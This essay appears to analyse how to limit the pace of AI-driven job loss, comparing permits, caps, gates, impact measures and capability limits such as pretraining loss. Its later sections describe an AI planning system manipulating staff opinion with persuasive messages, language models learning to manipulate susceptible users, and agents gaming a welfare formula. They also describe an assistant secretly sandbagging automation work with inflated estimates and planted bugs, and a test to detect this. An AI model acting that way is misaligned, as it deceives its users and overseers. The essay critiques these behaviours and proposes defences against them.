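Giving each deployment an equal share of the limit works only if the number of deployments stays fixed. If 100 deployments may each displace 0.02% of workers, the total can't exceed 2%. But if 250 employers install systems under the same rule, the total can reach 5% again. An employer who wants a bigger share can also split one project into two.

A limit on the total works better. The government could issue 200,000 permits a year and require employers to hold one for each worker they displace. If the permits sold at auction for £10,000 each, they would also raise £2 billion for the people who lose their jobs. The insurer's planning system could then check its plans against a rule never to schedule more dismissals than the firm has permits. Some permits should be valid only in certain regions, or employers might use them all in the same few towns.

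Someone still has to decide which dismissals count. According to Kandasamy, American employers blamed AI for 4,247 layoffs in 2023 and 54,836 in 2025. Even the higher figure is only about 0.03% of the workforce. These figures depend on the reasons employers choose to give, and many employers will give other reasons once a permit costs £10,000. Counting every dismissal in the occupations that AI affects most, whatever the stated cause, would be safer. That count would still leave out graduates who are never hired, so the government would need a separate limit on how fast entry-level hiring may fall.

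### Penalties, caps and gates

A rule can slow change by penalizing speed, capping it, or forbidding rapid change until society is ready. To compare these approaches, let v be the percentage of workers displaced in a year. Each percentage point of v brings b units of benefit, and each point above the public's tolerance, T, does h units of harm. Nobody knows T exactly, so suppose it is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 4%, and that h is 10.

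**A penalty** subtracts the expected harm from the benefit, and the planner picks the speed with the highest result:

value = b·v − h · average of max(0, v − T)

| Workers displaced per year | Value if b = 4 | Value if b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2% | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| 4% | −0.7 | 15.3 |
| 5% | −6.7 | 13.3 |

When b is 4, the planner chooses 2%. If AI improves and b doubles, it chooses 4%, which is too fast under two of the three possible tolerances. The faster pace is right if people would accept more disruption for more benefit, but wrong if their answer was a limit they wouldn't exceed for any benefit, like respondents in a choice experiment who refuse any amount of money.

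**A cap** is simply

v ≤ C

and it stays where it is when the benefits grow. Uncertainty about T affects where to put it. Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as the chance that it already exceeds people's tolerance is below b/h. With b at 4 that ratio is 0.4. Moving from 1% to 2% passes, because the chance that T is only 1% is a third. Going beyond 2% fails, because the chance that T is 1% or 2% is two thirds. If going too fast did three times as much harm, the ratio would be 0.13 and the best cap would be 1%. The drawback is waste. If the public would in fact have tolerated 4%, a cap of 2% gives up 8 units of benefit a year.

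The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when to prefer a cap and when to prefer a price. A cap is safer when harm climbs steeply beyond some point, and a price is safer when a cap in the wrong place would sacrifice a lot. Displacement could fit either description, since retraining courses fill up suddenly but people die when a cure arrives late. That is another reason to keep medicine out of the rule.

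**A gate** holds change at a low speed until some measure of readiness, R, reaches a target:

v ≤ 1% while R < 80%, then v ≤ 2%

R could be the share of displaced workers who find a new job within six months. A gate suits people whose tolerance depends on conditions, because the government can start at the lowest plausible tolerance and go faster once it has evidence that workers are coping. A ballot is also a gate, and so is a notice period, which opens when the two years are up.

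The formula has a second cap because, without one, employers could prepare their systems while they waited for the gate to open and then dismiss several years' worth of staff in the month it did. If readiness hovers around 80%, the limit could change every few months and nobody could plan. Opening the gate at 80% and closing it only below 70% would prevent that. The people who measure R shouldn't profit when it rises.

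### Earlier attempts to penalise side effects

AI researchers tried years ago to build penalties of this general kind, called impact measures, into systems. An impact measure penalizes a system for changing the world in ways its task doesn't require. The researchers had physical side effects in mind. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way, and programmers can't list everything it should leave alone.

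Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018, penalises a system for making situations unreachable:

penalty = average over situations of max(0, reachability if it had done nothing − reachability now)

After the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any situation with an intact vase, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving the vase is small, because the robot can move it back.

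Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, gives the system some extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. It then penalises any action that changes how well the system could achieve them:

penalty = average over goals of |achievable after this action − achievable after doing nothing|

Both depend on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. In 2020, Turner and colleagues got their method to work in SafeLife, a much larger game world, where agents finished their tasks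 while disturbing less of their surroundings.

The research later lost momentum as researchers turned to language models trained on human feedback, and no leading developer is known to train its models with either measure. Both measures would also be poorly suited to limiting the pace of social change. Nobody can list the situations a society might reach. Neither measure was meant to penalise speed, so twenty small steps can incur about the same penalty as one big one. Each of the 100 employers' systems would compare its own plan with a world in which the other 99 went ahead anyway, and calculate an impact of 0.05%.

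### Limits on capability

AI companies have so far discussed limits on their models rather than on layoffs, which makes sense because they control the models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified capability level. Applying this definition requires a way to measure capability.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, across an enormous collection of writing. Its loss is the average of

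−ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" for loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage, whose example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be.

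Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to a Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

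OpenAI's history supports the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so almost all the progress came from later stages of training. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were basing their laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs would produce more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

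Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit by changing the training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

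Even if companies report their models' loss per token honestly, the figures can't be compared directly, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 1 and 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem much closer to the limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix this fairly easily by testing every model on the same text, though it would also have to score them per word or per character.

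The remaining drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves at least as much attention as the models' performance.

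Even a better measure might not make a speed limit possible. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing scales of AI capability lack the equal units of a thermometer. A rise from 127 to 137 may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than one from 137 to 147, so "no more than 10 points a year" doesn't describe a constant speed. A gate depends less on equal units because it only requires knowing whether a model is above or below a threshold.

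A limit on loss could also cause a burst of progress later. Companies would keep inventing better training methods while they waited, and could use them all at once if someone relaxed the limit, broke it or stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, because the delay is useful in itself and companies could improve the rule over time. They note that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether a company had complied.

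Amodei's outline for legislation, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and is delaying one pretraining run by six weeks.

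| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are Lifland's median estimates, which have wide ranges and assume that companies keep to the wait throughout. He puts the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at two or three days. A few months could matter a great deal for preventing an AI from building its successors unsupervised. They make little difference to a claims handler who wants the transition to take 10 years instead of 5, and they would delay the transition more than lengthen it.

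### Smooth progress, sudden replacement

Even if developers could make AI capability rise steadily, jobs might disappear at an uneven rate. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms that can consist of people, AI agents or both. In the model, AI can get better at tasks such as coding and writing, or at coordination, which determines how productive a firm remains as it grows.

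In one of their examples, coordination stays at 0.96 while the AI's skill at tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. A firm that already employs both people and AI replaces its human specialists with AI. Their number falls smoothly from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero by the time the AI's skill reaches about 3.3.

In another example, the AI's skill stays at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. Twelve specialists work in firms without AI, and at first the improvement doesn't affect their jobs. But when coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms can produce more cheaply than all-human firms. The human firms close, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero at once.

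Suppose coordination improves by 0.01 a month. The specialists then lose their jobs after five months. If a law halves the speed of AI progress, they get five more months of work but still lose their jobs all at once. If nobody warns them, they may not use the extra time, because nothing in their own employment figures shows that the drop is coming.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are results of a model, not forecasts. The model compares markets that have already settled, so it leaves out the time real firms need to win customers, get licences and build data centres. Those delays would spread the losses over a longer period. AI agents also still coordinate badly. In research the paper cites, teams of them failed at 41 to 87% of tasks. A government that wanted early warning of sudden replacement should therefore watch how well agents work together, and compare the prices of AI-only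 firms with those of their human competitors.

The example also shows a loophole in the permit scheme. An insurer staffed entirely by AI has no employees to dismiss, so it would never need a permit, while the older insurer it drives out of business would need hundreds. The government could close this loophole by limiting the share of a market that AI-only firms may gain each year. At 5% a year, they would need 20 years to take over claims work completely. Customers would pay higher prices, and badly run human firms would get undeserved protection, so such a limit makes most sense where replacement would otherwise be very sudden.

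### A system that changes people's minds instead

Suppose the insurer rewards its planning system for the share of staff who are content with the pace of change, now 40%. Spreading the closure over another year would raise that share to 55% and cost £6 million. Sending staff friendly, personalised messages saying that insurance has an exciting future would raise it to 60% and cost £50,000, so the system will send the messages.

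If an AI system's actions can change what people want, its designer has to choose between their earlier and later wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each either gives the system a reason to influence people in ways they wouldn't want or makes it so cautious that it does little for them.

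Later that year, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the others. An auditor who looked at average conversations would have seen little wrong. Kandasamy found a similar problem that didn't involve persuasion. His simulated agents got high scores on his own welfare formula by combining a lot of automation with little redistribution, which defeated the formula's purpose.

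As a safeguard, the system's objective should not include people's contentment. An independent body should measure people's tolerance before the system starts work, and the system should treat the result as a limit it can't alter. Limits on displacement and minimum levels of compensation should apply no matter how much people approve of the pace. The same body should also track approval among some people who have no contact with the system. If approval rises by 20 points among staff who get the system's messages but by only 2 points among the rest, the messages may be influencing opinion, and somebody should review them.

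### Old answers, other countries and quiet sabotage

A tolerance fixed in advance will go out of date. Someone who accepted 2% a year when jobs were plentiful may want 1% in a recession, or 4% once the country has better unemployment insurance. A limit therefore needs an expiry date, perhaps two years away, and a list of events that trigger a new survey sooner, such as unemployment above 6%. The new sample should include people who have had little contact with the AI systems, or the systems' influence on their users will affect the new limit. If nobody renews the limit in time, the law should keep the old one in force for a fixed period, say six months, and require parliament to vote before that period ends. If the limit lapsed at once, employers who want to go faster would have a reason to stall the survey.

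Companies can also avoid a limit by moving work to places that don't have one. The insurer could close its claims department and buy the same service from a company abroad that uses AI. It would have deployed no AI at home, but all 400 people would still be out of work. The remedy is to attach the limit to the sale, so that anyone who sells insurance in the country needs permits for the local jobs lost when a supplier takes over the work, wherever the supplier is. The European Union does something similar with carbon by charging importers for emissions that took place elsewhere. Protecting an insurer that sells mostly abroad from faster foreign rivals would require an agreement between countries.

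An AI assistant might also slow things down without telling anyone. Suppose it learned in training that rapid job loss is bad, and a programmer asks it to help automate the claims department. It could exaggerate how long the work will take, ignore an easy solution or leave in a few bugs. Even if the claims staff were grateful, nobody gave the assistant the authority to do this, and the programmer can't appeal against a decision she doesn't know about. Her managers will just think the tool is unreliable. An assistant that deceives its users to protect jobs may also deceive them for worse reasons.

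Both Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec rule this out. The constitution tells Claude not to secretly hold back effort, but lets it openly decline tasks it objects to. The Model Spec tells models not to pass off deliberately poor work as their best. So if an assistant finds that a plan exceeds the legal limit, it should say so and stop. If the plan is within the limit, the assistant should either do the job properly or openly refuse.

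Developers can test whether their models follow this rule. They can give a model the same programming task twice, describing it once as a way to clear a backlog and once as a way to replace 400 people, and have someone who hasn't seen the descriptions count the errors. If the model makes mistakes in 3% of the backlog code and 9% of the layoff code, over enough trials to rule out chance, it is secretly slowing the work down.
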